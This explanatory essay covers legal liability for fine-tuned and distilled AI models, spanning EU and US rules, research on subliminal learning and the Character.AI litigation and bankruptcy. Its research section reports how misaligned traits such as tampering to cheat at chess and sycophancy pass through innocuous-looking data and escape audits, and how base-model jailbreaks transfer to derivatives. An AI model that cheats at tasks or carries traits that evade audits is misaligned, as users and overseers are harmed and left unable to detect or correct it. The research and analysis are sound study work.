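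Most of this is not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules. According to Mayer Brown, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for uses such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to safety components in regulated products. Systems already in service by then will generally be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A later modification may therefore determine both whether the rules apply to an older system and who must follow them.

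The Commission has promised guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain, but it had not yet issued them when Schnurr wrote in June 2026. Duball (2026) reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that on 19 May, after missing a February deadline, the Commission published draft guidelines on the related question of which systems count as high-risk.

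### Derivatives in American law

California came close to adopting a more detailed rule on derivative models in 2024. Senate Bill 1047 would have applied to "covered models", which took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million worth of computing power to train. Anyone who used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, to fine-tune a covered model would have become the developer of a new one.

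Below that threshold, the result was a "covered model derivative", and the original developer kept much of the responsibility for it. The bill also applied this term to unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. The original developer had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor the derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harms, such as mass-casualty attacks. It also had to be able to shut down the model and any derivatives it controlled, but not other derivatives.

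For a model that only just qualified as covered, California's SB 1047 would have set the threshold at 30% of the original compute, almost the same as the EU's one third. The gap widens for larger models. If the original took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a modifier in the EU becomes the provider at about 1.7 × 10²⁶, whereas SB 1047 would have transferred responsibility at 3 × 10²⁵, or 6%. A fixed threshold is easier to apply because a modifier that knows the original is a covered model needs to measure only its own compute.

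SB 1047 was clearer than the EU guidelines about small modifications because it specified who had to consider them. Developers of open-weight models objected that they could not control what strangers did with their weights. The bill required only reasonable care, but a court might have found that releasing the weights of a sufficiently dangerous model was careless. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing among other things that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous.

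A year later Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, which has no category for derivatives. It applies to "frontier models" trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. This wording prevents a laboratory from avoiding the threshold by splitting one training effort into several smaller ones.

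The law is less clear when two companies do the work. Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and another company adds 3 × 10²⁵. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, enough for a frontier model. But the law defines a frontier developer by the computing power a person has used or intends to use, and neither company has used 10²⁶ operations. On the most natural reading, a frontier model can exist without a frontier developer, so nobody has to publish safety information about it.

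SB 53 does require a company that is already a frontier developer to publish a new transparency report before or when it releases a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. The law sets no compute threshold for a substantial modification, so a dangerous change that used little compute could qualify.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered a smaller model distilled from one of these if the computing power for the smaller model cost more than $5 million. Unlike the EU's ratio, this rule would have covered a student model because it was distilled from a covered teacher, even if the two had entirely different weights.

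However, the clause would have affected few companies. The Act's duties applied to "large developers", defined as those that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A start-up that spent $6 million on distilling a frontier model would have made a frontier model without becoming a large developer. The clause mattered mainly for leading laboratories that distil their own models into cheaper versions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to SB 53. If the amended version simply adopts California's definition of a frontier model, it will no longer include the distillation clause.

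None of the American texts would make Cursor responsible for Composer 2 as the developer of a frontier model, assuming that the earlier estimates are roughly right:

| Text | When a modifier takes on duties | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | Its compute exceeds a third of the original's | Covered, with a ratio of about 3 |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | It fine-tunes a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, costing over $10 million | Not covered, because K2.5 took less than 10²⁶ |
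| SB 53 | It uses more than 10²⁶ operations itself, on the most natural reading | Not covered, because even the total is about 2.4 × 10²⁵ |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | It trains or distils a frontier model and has spent over $100 million on such models | Not covered, because neither model reaches 10²⁶ |

Federal law could still displace the state rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and asked advisers to draft legislation that would override them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so a company covered by SB 53 has to comply unless Congress overrides the law or a court blocks it.

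## Experiments on traits and flaws that pass from one model to another

Compute thresholds measure how much a modifier trained a model, but a dispute over harm usually depends on where a particular flaw came from. The base model may already have had it, or the modifier's training data may have introduced it. If another AI wrote that data, the flaw may have come from that AI, even when nothing in the data reveals it.

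### Traits hidden in unrelated data

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described this last effect and called it subliminal learning. *Nature* published the work in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, according to Nature Asia. The basic experiment has four steps:

1. Researchers give a teacher model a trait, for instance with a system prompt telling it that it loves owls.
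2. The teacher continues lists of numbers.
3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. Researchers fine-tune a student on the remaining lists, starting from the same base model as the teacher, and ask for its favourite animal.

A control student receives the same training on numbers from a model without the trait. If only the student trained on numbers from the model with the trait starts naming owls, that trait is the likely cause. Cloud and colleagues also used computer code and written reasoning instead of numbers, and found that students could pick up misaligned behaviour as well as a fondness for animals.

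OpenAI has since withdrawn the fine-tuning service used for the main experiments on subliminal learning, so van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the work on open-weight models in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They confirmed the effect and showed that it extends to preferences for particular people. After training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for Donald Trump, a Qwen student named him in about 78% of its answers to questions about politicians, compared with about 0.06% for the control student.

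More consequential traits can pass too. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) made a teacher model that cheated at chess by tampering with the game, then trained student models on its number lists. This training used the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens, which contain more information than its text alone. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for the control students. Skill at counting letters passed through text alone. Training a student on a letter-counting teacher's answers to unrelated questions raised its counting accuracy from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%.

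A teacher model may be able to pass on a trait without writing anything. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that an AI judge passed a trait to a student model through its scores, though the researchers could establish this in only 17 of 48 set-ups.

### Why a shared base matters

Subliminal learning usually requires the teacher and student to have the same base model. Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that preferences for three animals did not pass between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. For example, a Qwen student named dogs in 10.1% of answers before it was trained by an OLMo teacher that preferred dogs, and in 5.2% afterward.

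Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, gives a simplified calculation that helps to explain this. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the base's by a small change, Δ. The teacher's outputs then differ by about JΔ, where J is a table showing how much each output moves when each weight changes. If a student starts from the base and training begins to close this gap, its first step is in the direction JᵀJΔ, where Jᵀ is J with rows and columns swapped. The overlap between that step and the teacher's own change is

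Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0.

A square can't be negative, so the student's first step never moves it away from the teacher, even if the teacher's outputs are only numbers. A student with a different base has a different J, so the guarantee no longer applies. The calculation does not show how far the student will move or which traits it will acquire.

Using a different base model for the student reduces the risk that it will pick up the teacher's traits and flaws, but does not eliminate it. Madl removed a company's name from what a student had to imitate, but the student still learned to favour the name through related words, a route that did not depend on shared starting weights.

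### How robust the effect is

Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in Ministral, and some Qwen students became less likely to name their teacher's favourite animal. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues found that the effect also depended on the training method. It peaked at intermediate adapter sizes and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

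Nief and colleagues also found that subliminal learning depended on the system prompt. A Qwen student trained on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of answers when the system prompt was the same as in training. With an empty prompt, this fell to 12.9%, close to the original model's 8.9%. They conclude that subliminal learning is fragile. That is only partly reassuring, since LoRA is a popular fine-tuning method and a developer may well use the same system prompt in training and in the product.

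The trait can also survive several rounds of training. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained an owl-loving teacher, then ten generations of students. Each student was a fresh copy of the base model, trained on numbers its predecessor had generated. The share of answers mentioning owls fell from 100% in the teachers to 55.6% in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth. The base model mentioned owls in none of 300 answers. The researchers chose two of their three chains of models partly because much of the data passed the filter, so these rates may not be typical.

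### Weaknesses inherited through the weights

A fine-tuned model can inherit a flaw from its base model even when no teacher model is involved. *One Leak Away* (2025) found that jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety rules, transferred significantly better to a fine-tuned model when they were developed on its own base than on unrelated models. A company that keeps its fine-tuned model's weights secret is therefore still exposed if attackers can study the base.

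Biases can persist in the same way. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) reports that a correction learned on base Llama and Mistral models also removed much of the stereotyping from their fine-tuned versions. The researchers conclude that ordinary fine-tuning can't remove such biases, and that correcting a base model would largely correct the models fine-tuned from it. Prompting may not help much either. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested several prompts designed to reduce bias and found none that worked consistently across models, tasks and demographic groups.

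Further training can reduce a model's biases more than prompting does. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) studied a model's habit of repeating one answer when many would be acceptable, such as always naming the same butterfly. They call the habit deep if it persists when the question is reworded, and found that deep habits more often came from the base model. Additional training reduced the share of questions with a deep habit from 10.8% to 6.3%, and the share with a shallow one from 25.0% to 14.7%. They describe deep habits as harder to remove because the fall in percentage points was smaller, but both shares fell by about two fifths. Changing the system prompt removed only about 15% of the deep habits and 23% of the shallow ones.

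### Whether the modifier could have found the flaw

A modifier who reads the training data can catch visible errors, such as wrong drug doses. Subliminal traits are much harder to find. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for pandas from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where 0.50 is chance and 1 is perfect.

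Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found traces of the teacher's trait in the changes that the data would make to a model's weights, and think this could help with audits. But Madl found no reliable way to predict transfer in language models before training. Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong, passed to students at about 63% of the teacher's strength, and none of the four audits Madl tried detected it.

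Suppose a company buys 10,000 worked arithmetic problems to improve its Qwen-based assistant. The vendor generated them with a fine-tuned copy of the same Qwen model, and that copy cheats when it can't finish a task. The company reads every problem and finds nothing wrong, but its assistant starts cheating too.

The company can't fairly be blamed for missing a signal that specialists struggle to detect, but it could have asked which model wrote the problems and chosen a supplier that used a different base. It could also have tested the assistant on tasks that can't be completed honestly. A court might reasonably consider these precautions part of ordinary care, especially now that the risk is publicly known. The vendor has less excuse, because it could have tested its own model for cheating before selling the model's answers.

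### Whether the original developer could have foreseen it

The developer of a base model can look for jailbreaks and biases before release, and the 2025 findings make it foreseeable that models derived from it will inherit some of them. The developer is also best placed to fix them, since one correction can benefit many derivatives. Hacker and Holweg argue that an original developer generally shouldn't be liable for risks that arise only from someone else's use of its model, but make an exception if it failed to warn about known limitations. An inherited jailbreak that the developer knew about but didn't disclose would be a strong case for that exception.

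The case of the assistant that learned to cheat is different because Alibaba, which made the Qwen base, had no part in training the vendor's copy and could not have known that it cheated. The shared base only made it easier for the trait to pass from one copy to the other. Alibaba could warn customers about this general risk, but not about this vendor.

### Comparing the base with the derivative

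Vo, Dang and colleagues compared the published base and fine-tuned versions of Olmo-3-7B by asking them each question thirty times. Hacker and Holweg recommend this kind of comparison for tracing a flaw.

When asked for a random popular butterfly, the base model answered "Monarch" 93% of the time and the fine-tuned version 100%, so the habit was inherited. When asked for a big cat, the base model answered "Lion" most often, at 31%, while the fine-tuned version answered "Tiger" 87% of the time. The base model can't have given "Tiger" more than 31% of the time, so the rate of "Tiger" answers rose by at least 56 percentage points. That is more than five times the standard error for samples of this size, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

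The comparison shows that fine-tuning introduced the preference for tigers. If the model had recommended an unsuitable drug, the same evidence would point to whoever fine-tuned it. The training data also contains a request for a random big cat with the answer "Tiger". Such direct evidence is rare, but an investigator can show at which stage the flaw appeared without it.

The same method can mislead when fine-tuning brings out a tendency that the base already had. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, measured cognitive biases in two models, OLMo and T5. One was belief bias, which means judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of by its logic. On their scale from −1 to 1, zero means no systematic bias and a negative score means the opposite of the usual human bias. They then swapped the two models' fine-tuning data:

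| Base model | Before fine-tuning | After its usual fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on the other model's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 0.04 | −0.32 | Mostly still negative |
| T5 | −0.03 | 0.50 | Mostly still positive |

The direction of T5's bias seems to come mainly from the base model, although the bias appeared only after fine-tuning. T5 usually became biased in that direction even with different fine-tuning data, and the same data did not usually make OLMo biased in that direction. An investigator who compared only the second and third columns would conclude that the fine-tuning data had caused the bias in T5, because the base model scored almost zero. If one company had built the base model and another had fine-tuned it, that comparison would have wrongly cleared the original developer.

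Results across 32 biases support the same conclusion, though less strongly. Models with the same base model resembled one another more than models with the same fine-tuning data did. But the groups overlapped a lot, and repeating the training with a different random seed sometimes changed a score substantially. The main experiment also used only two base models.

An investigator can improve the comparison by adding a control, as the subliminal learning experiments do. In the arithmetic case, the base doesn't cheat and the assistant does, so testing only those two models would point to the company. If the investigator also trains a copy of the base on the same problems with answers from an honest model, and that copy doesn't cheat, the evidence points to the vendor's model. The investigator needs the company's training settings and the name of the model that wrote the original answers, and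 has to repeat the experiment several times to allow for chance.

Distillation can create the same ambiguity when the teacher and student have different base models. *R1dacted* (2025) reports that the small models DeepSeek distilled from R1 showed signs of R1's political censorship in a very small proportion of their answers. An investigator would need to test both R1 and the original Qwen model before deciding where a Qwen-based student's refusal came from.

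The investigator also has to test the model the way customers used it. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues found that their tenth-generation students never mentioned owls when the system prompt was empty, although measurements inside the models still showed traces of the trait. Testing only for the teacher's exact trait can also miss what was passed on, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students sometimes acquired a related preference instead, such as one for a different colour.

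Compressing a model can strengthen or weaken a trait it inherited from another model. Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, gave Qwen students a hidden preference for pandas. The students named pandas about 55% of the time, compared with 17% for the controls. One method of 4-bit quantization raised the students' rate to about 64%, while another lowered it to about 29%. The controls hardly changed. A company could therefore make an inherited flaw worse just by compressing a model, and a test of the uncompressed version would not show the change.

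## A lawsuit against the supplier of a chatbot's underlying technology

Tracing a flaw to a company further up the supply chain helps an injured person only if the law lets them sue that company. California's ban on blaming the AI restricts what defendants may argue, but it doesn't determine whom a person can sue. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother in Florida sued both the company behind a chatbot app and Google, where the company's founders had previously worked. Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let nearly all of the mother's claims proceed, including one that treats Google as the maker of a component part (*Order*, 2025).

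### What the complaint alleged

Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, was 14 when he began using Character.AI in April 2023. The app lets people talk to AI characters, some based on fiction and some presented as therapists, and was then rated for ages twelve and up. Garcia alleged that her son became addicted within a couple of months and believed the characters were real. He died by suicide in February 2024. In her complaint, Garcia criticised the app's design as well as what the characters wrote. The characters imitated human habits such as stuttering, and many insisted they were real people. The company didn't confirm users' ages, and users couldn't exclude indecent content.

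Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas developed a language model called LaMDA while they were engineers at Google, and wanted to release it in 2021. Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had warned that people might read too much meaning into such a model's text. According to the complaint, Google still encouraged the two men to continue developing the technology, and they started work on their new company, Character Technologies, before leaving in November 2021. Garcia also alleged that the model behind Character.AI was "invented and initially built at Google". She made this allegation "on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that the plaintiff believes something but can't yet prove it.

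In May 2023 Google began supplying Character Technologies with cloud computing, including specialised chips, in return for a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. In August 2024 Google licensed the company's model and rehired both founders in a deal worth $2.7 billion. The deal came five months after Sewell's death, so it can't have contributed to the death, but it is some evidence of how close the two companies were.

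Google denied liability, arguing that it had neither made nor distributed the app, that the complaint identified no proprietary Google component in it, and that Google had not substantially participated in integrating one. It described itself as an investor and service provider that knew of no wrongdoing.

### The component-part doctrine

In much of American product law, the maker of a defective product owes damages even if it was careful. The maker of a part has a better defence, because it often has no say in the finished product. Conway applied a Florida rule based on the *Restatement of Torts*, another of the influential summaries of American law, which makes the supplier of a part liable in two situations:

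- **Defective part:** the part itself was defective and caused the harm.
- **Integration:** the supplier substantially participated in integrating the part into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

Suppose an engine maker supplies an engine with no defects, then helps a carmaker fit it so close to the fuel line that the line overheats. The car is defective, and the engine maker helped create the defect.

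Conway first had to decide whether Google had supplied a component. If Garcia meant only that Character Technologies had used technology similar to LaMDA's, which Google had made public, then Google had not. Conway cited a case in which generic drug makers had copied brand-name companies' labels, and the court held that the brand-name companies had not supplied those labels as components. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to Character.AI's development, and Conway accepted this as enough.

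Conway relied mainly on the cloud services when she considered integration. Garcia alleged that without Google's chips, Character.AI "wouldn't be a product". Conway contrasted this with a case in which a manufacturer had designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn, and the court found that joint design alone was not substantial participation.

This is the weakest part of her reasoning. Every large model needs computing power, and a supplier can be indispensable without influencing the design, just as an electricity company can. Google's alleged contribution of its AI technology is more relevant, but Garcia would have found it the hardest part to prove.

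The alleged defect was the model's human-like manner, which led Sewell to attribute too much meaning to its words. Google's employees had described a similar danger with LaMDA. Conway treated the app as a product only where the claims arose from its design, such as the missing age checks, and not from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defect is hard to classify this way because a model's manner of speaking is arguably both design and expression. Eric Goldman, a law professor who criticised the decision in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls the line between the two "illusory".

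Garcia's second claim against Google was for aiding and abetting, which required her to show that Google actually knew of the wrongdoing and substantially assisted it. Routine business services don't count as substantial assistance. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided the terrorist group ISIS, which had used their platforms like any other user. Conway distinguished Google's services because, on the facts alleged, Google had adapted them to Character Technologies' needs. She thought Google's internal research on LaMDA could support an inference that the company knew of the wrongdoing. Goldman points out that Conway couldn't yet consider what either company had done since 2021 to correct the problem, which might have changed the result later.

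### What the ruling decided and how the case ended

The defendants had asked Conway to dismiss the case before hearing any evidence. At that stage a judge takes the plaintiff's factual allegations as true and asks whether they would support a claim. Conway therefore did not decide whether Google had built any part of Character.AI, whether the app was defective, or whether anyone was liable.

Some accounts overstate what the court decided. *Is an AI Chatbot a "Product"?* (Edwards, Saxon and Harmon, 2025), a law firm's summary, presents Google's substantial participation as a conclusion when it was only an allegation. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), a statement by lawyers for Garcia, says that a language model's outputs are not protected speech, but Conway wrote only that she was "not prepared" to hold that they were speech at that stage.

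Goldman thinks the ruling suggests that any developer who offers a model for others to build on could be strictly liable for the resulting harm. Developers might then stop letting others customise their models and sell only their own finished products. This fear is somewhat exaggerated, because the component-part rule still makes a supplier liable only if the model is defective or the supplier substantially participated in integrating it. But if ordinary cloud services can count as participation, many more companies could face long litigation before a court considers the evidence.

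Goldman also predicted more such lawsuits. In September 2025, families filed three new complaints against both companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025).

In January 2026 Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, according to the Associated Press (2026). The court documents did not disclose the terms. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the Florida court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) dates the settlement and dismissal to October. The case ended without a trial, so no court decided whether the model came from Google. Other judges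 may still find Conway's order persuasive, but it doesn't bind them.

### Three kinds of model supplier

Suppose a start-up sells a companion chatbot that keeps a vulnerable user talking for hours and discourages him from seeking help. He is harmed and sues whoever supplied the underlying model. His chances of winning depend heavily on how the start-up obtained that model.

If a laboratory's engineers helped the start-up fine-tune the model, the user can argue that they took part in designing the product. They might, for example, have suggested rewarding the model for longer conversations, knowing that lonely people would use the app. The laboratory would reply that it only advised on someone else's design. The *Restatement*'s commentary partly supports this reply, because neither technical advice nor building a part to a customer's specifications is by itself substantial participation. The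 outcome would probably depend on whether emails and training records show that the laboratory's engineers proposed the reward, which would go well beyond giving advice.

A laboratory that offers fine-tuning through an API may never speak to its customer. The start-up uploads 5,000 sample conversations, and the laboratory's software trains the model, stores the weights and generates every answer. The user could argue that the laboratory is more involved than a company that rents out chips, and that it could have inspected the conversations or refused the job. The laboratory would answer that it runs the same automated service for everyone, and that the start-up alone chose the data, the audience and the app.

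The laboratory has the better argument on integration, unless it reviewed this customer's data or ignored complaints about the app. *Taamneh* concerned aiding and abetting, but a judge might similarly distinguish a standard service from a tailored one here. The laboratory could still be liable for a defective part if its own model already discouraged people from seeking help, or if its training service weakened the model's safeguards without warning.

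A developer that only publishes a model's weights has not helped anyone integrate the model into a product, so the user would have to show that the model itself was defective. The strongest argument for liability is that the developer could have corrected a dangerous flaw once, before release, whereas an uncorrected flaw reaches everyone who downloads the weights. A disclaimer in the licence would not normally defeat the claim, because the user never agreed to it.

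The developer would argue that a general-purpose model is like steel, which isn't defective merely because someone makes a bad ladder out of it. It would also argue that the start-up chose the use, changed the weights and could have tested the result. The developer might add that it isn't strictly liable because it sold nothing, and strict liability applies to businesses that sell or otherwise distribute products commercially. That argument is weaker for a company that gives a model away to promote its paid services.

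Conway's remark about public technology protects this developer less than it seems to, because she was discussing a company that might have built something similar to LaMDA, whereas a start-up that downloads weights uses the developer's actual model. Even so, the user would probably lose unless tests showed the same flaw in the unmodified weights. If they did, he would still have to persuade the court that the flaw was a defect and not a known limitation that any competent company would have dealt with before selling a companion app.

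### When the company nearest the user runs out of money

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Investors had valued it at more than $1 billion in March 2023, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had more than $50 million in debt when it filed.

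The company named potential liabilities from litigation as one cause of its bankruptcy, but it was losing money anyway. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), relying partly on reporting by 404 Media, puts the company's spending on computing in 2025 at $10 million a month. Its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. Garcia had alleged that Google's 2024 deal left behind "a shell of a company". The bankruptcy gives that allegation some support, although the company ran for another two years and might well have failed without the deal.

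A company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for the app, the brand and the AI models on 1 December. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) values the bid at over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney is to pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of Character.ai's intellectual property. The bankruptcy court has not yet approved either sale and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

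Secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy are generally paid first, and injured people usually share what is left with the other unsecured creditors. If $15 million remained for claims totalling $75 million, each creditor would receive 20 cents on the dollar, and a family with a $5 million claim would get $1 million. Liability insurance might increase that amount.

The family can't simply pursue the buyer either. The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) explains that the company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of all claims, as far as the law allows. The buyer would then be responsible for harm it causes by running the app, but not for earlier harm unless it agrees to take on that liability. The same models could stay in use, while the people they had already harmed would be left with a claim against a company with almost no assets.

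This makes a solvent supplier such as Google an attractive defendant. Bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits against the bankrupt company but generally not those against others. Still, a family that won at trial might not have recovered all its damages from Google. Florida largely abolished joint and several liability in 2006, so Google would generally have owed only its own share of the damages.

Public authorities can ask for remedies that apply to the model itself. Jones reports that state attorneys general asked the bankruptcy court on 20 November to exclude certain sensitive data, and the models trained on it, from the sale. They cited cases in which the Federal Trade Commission had ordered companies to destroy models. In 2022, for example, it required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy any models built with personal information that its Kurbo programme had collected from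 children under 13. An order to destroy the models could prevent further misuse of the data, but it would not compensate anyone and would leave less to sell for the creditors.

Future claimants may find it harder than Garcia did to find a solvent supplier to sue. Bot Mutiny reports that Character Technologies had begun post-training open-weight models instead of developing its own, in order to save money. If one of those models harmed someone, the supplier might be a developer that had only published the weights.

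## The EU's new product liability rules applied to a modified model

In the Florida case, the judge had to decide whether a chatbot app was a product. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) settles that question for the EU by defining products to include software, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. It also treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. If a defect injures someone, the manufacturer owes compensation even if it was careful.

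The Directive replaces one from 1985. Member states have to write the new one into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Austria's justice ministry had produced a draft, but the government had sent no bill to parliament by 4 December.

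If Austria is late in putting the Directive into national law, an injured person there can't simply rely on the Directive against a company, because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private parties. Austrian courts would have to interpret the existing 1988 law in line with the Directive, as far as the 1988 law's wording allows. National laws should differ little once they are in place, since the Directive forbids stricter or more lenient rules except on a few points.

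The new rules apply to products supplied after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The old rules still govern earlier products, and Januschewsky notes that lawyers disputed whether those rules covered software. This matters for derivative models because developers released most of today's base models before that date.

### Defects, learning and damage

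A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its foreseeable uses, including some kinds of misuse, and the needs of its intended users. The European Parliament and Council explain in the preamble that a manufacturer can't escape liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects", so a notice that AI makes mistakes will not excuse a dangerous app.

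A court may also find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Legislators had life-sustaining medical devices in mind, but the idea suits models well because copies of a weights file are identical. One successful claim could therefore make the next much easier.

Courts must take into account a product's ability to learn after sale. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after it supplied the product, but it loses this defence if the cause was software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. Suppose a company's agent retrains its app every week on users' conversations, and the tenth update makes the app dangerous. The company is liable for that update just as it would be for a defect in the first version. Arguing that the agent acted on its own is no defence, because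 liability does not depend on fault.

Only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, or loss of data they don't use for work. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that companies that sell AI agents under their own brand are therefore strictly liable if an agent injures a customer, but not if it loses the customer's money.

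Victims of discrimination, defamation or purely financial loss must rely on national law, which usually requires them to prove fault. In 2013, for example, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google could be liable for defamatory search suggestions once it knew about them. Hacker and Holweg expect courts to apply similar reasoning to companies that fine-tune language models.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the AI Act gives people who have suffered harm no right to compensation.

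### A patient who followed bad advice

Suppose a company in Leipzig sells an app that answers questions about medicines. Early in 2027 it tells an AI agent to fine-tune a newly released open-weight model for the app. The agent collects 2,000 conversations from a patients' forum, trains the model for twenty minutes and reports that users should find its answers more helpful. A woman who takes lithium for bipolar disorder asks whether she can take ibuprofen every day for back pain, and the app tells her it is safe. Ibuprofen can raise lithium in the blood to a toxic level, and she suffers lasting nerve damage.

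The company is the manufacturer of the app, because the Directive's definition covers anyone who develops a product, has someone else develop it, or presents it under their own name. The patient therefore doesn't need to show that the fine-tuning was a substantial modification. The agent can't be the manufacturer, because only a natural or legal person can be one.

The company's lawyers might argue that medical advice is information, which the Directive does not treat as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product, even though a reader had a toxic skin reaction after following its advice. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes.

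The patient would answer that the newspaper printed a fixed text, whereas the app's software generates each reply. The preamble refers to damage that software causes "through its execution". Her argument seems better, especially because exempting answers in words would leave most chatbots outside the Directive. But the text doesn't say how to distinguish software from information, so a German court might well refer the question to the Court of Justice.

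She would find it harder to sue the supplier of the agent, because the agent is not part of the app and resembles a machine tool in a factory. She could claim that the agent was itself a defective product, but she would have to show how much safety people may expect from software that trains models. She would also have to trace her injury back to the agent's failure through everything the company did afterwards.

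### Suing the publisher of the weights

If a defective component makes a product defective, the component's maker is liable alongside the product's manufacturer. A component can be intangible, so a model's weights probably qualify. Hacker and Holweg read the Directive as covering models, and its definition of a component as "any item" supports them. The publisher might object that the preamble mentions AI systems but not models, and that it excludes "mere source code", which, like weights, does nothing until someone runs it.

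The publisher's best chance of avoiding liability is the exclusion for software that is free and open-source and is supplied outside commercial activity. Many open-weight models fail at least one of these two conditions.

The licence must let everyone run, copy, study, change and redistribute the software. The MIT licence does this, but the Llama 4 and Gemma 3 licences restrict how people use the models. The preamble also refers to openly shared source code, so a publisher that releases weights but keeps its training code and data secret may not meet that description, even under an MIT licence.

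The supply must also be non-commercial. A university that posts a model for other researchers should meet this condition, and uploading a file to an open repository is not commercial in itself. But the Directive covers products that businesses give away, for instance in a sponsoring campaign. A laboratory that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid services seems much closer to that case than to the university's. Januschewsky, who develops software commercially, also suspects that the business context matters more than the lack of a price, but isn't certain.

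If the exclusion applies, the patient has one fewer party to sue but can still claim compensation. A manufacturer that builds free software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software, so the company in Leipzig bears the whole loss.

If the exclusion does not apply, the publisher can still argue that its weights were not defective. If tests show that the original model reliably warns people about lithium and ibuprofen, the publisher should win. If the original model gives the same bad advice, the publisher could say that nobody is entitled to expect reliable medical advice from an unadapted general model, though this would be a weaker argument if the publisher had advertised the model's scores on medical tests.

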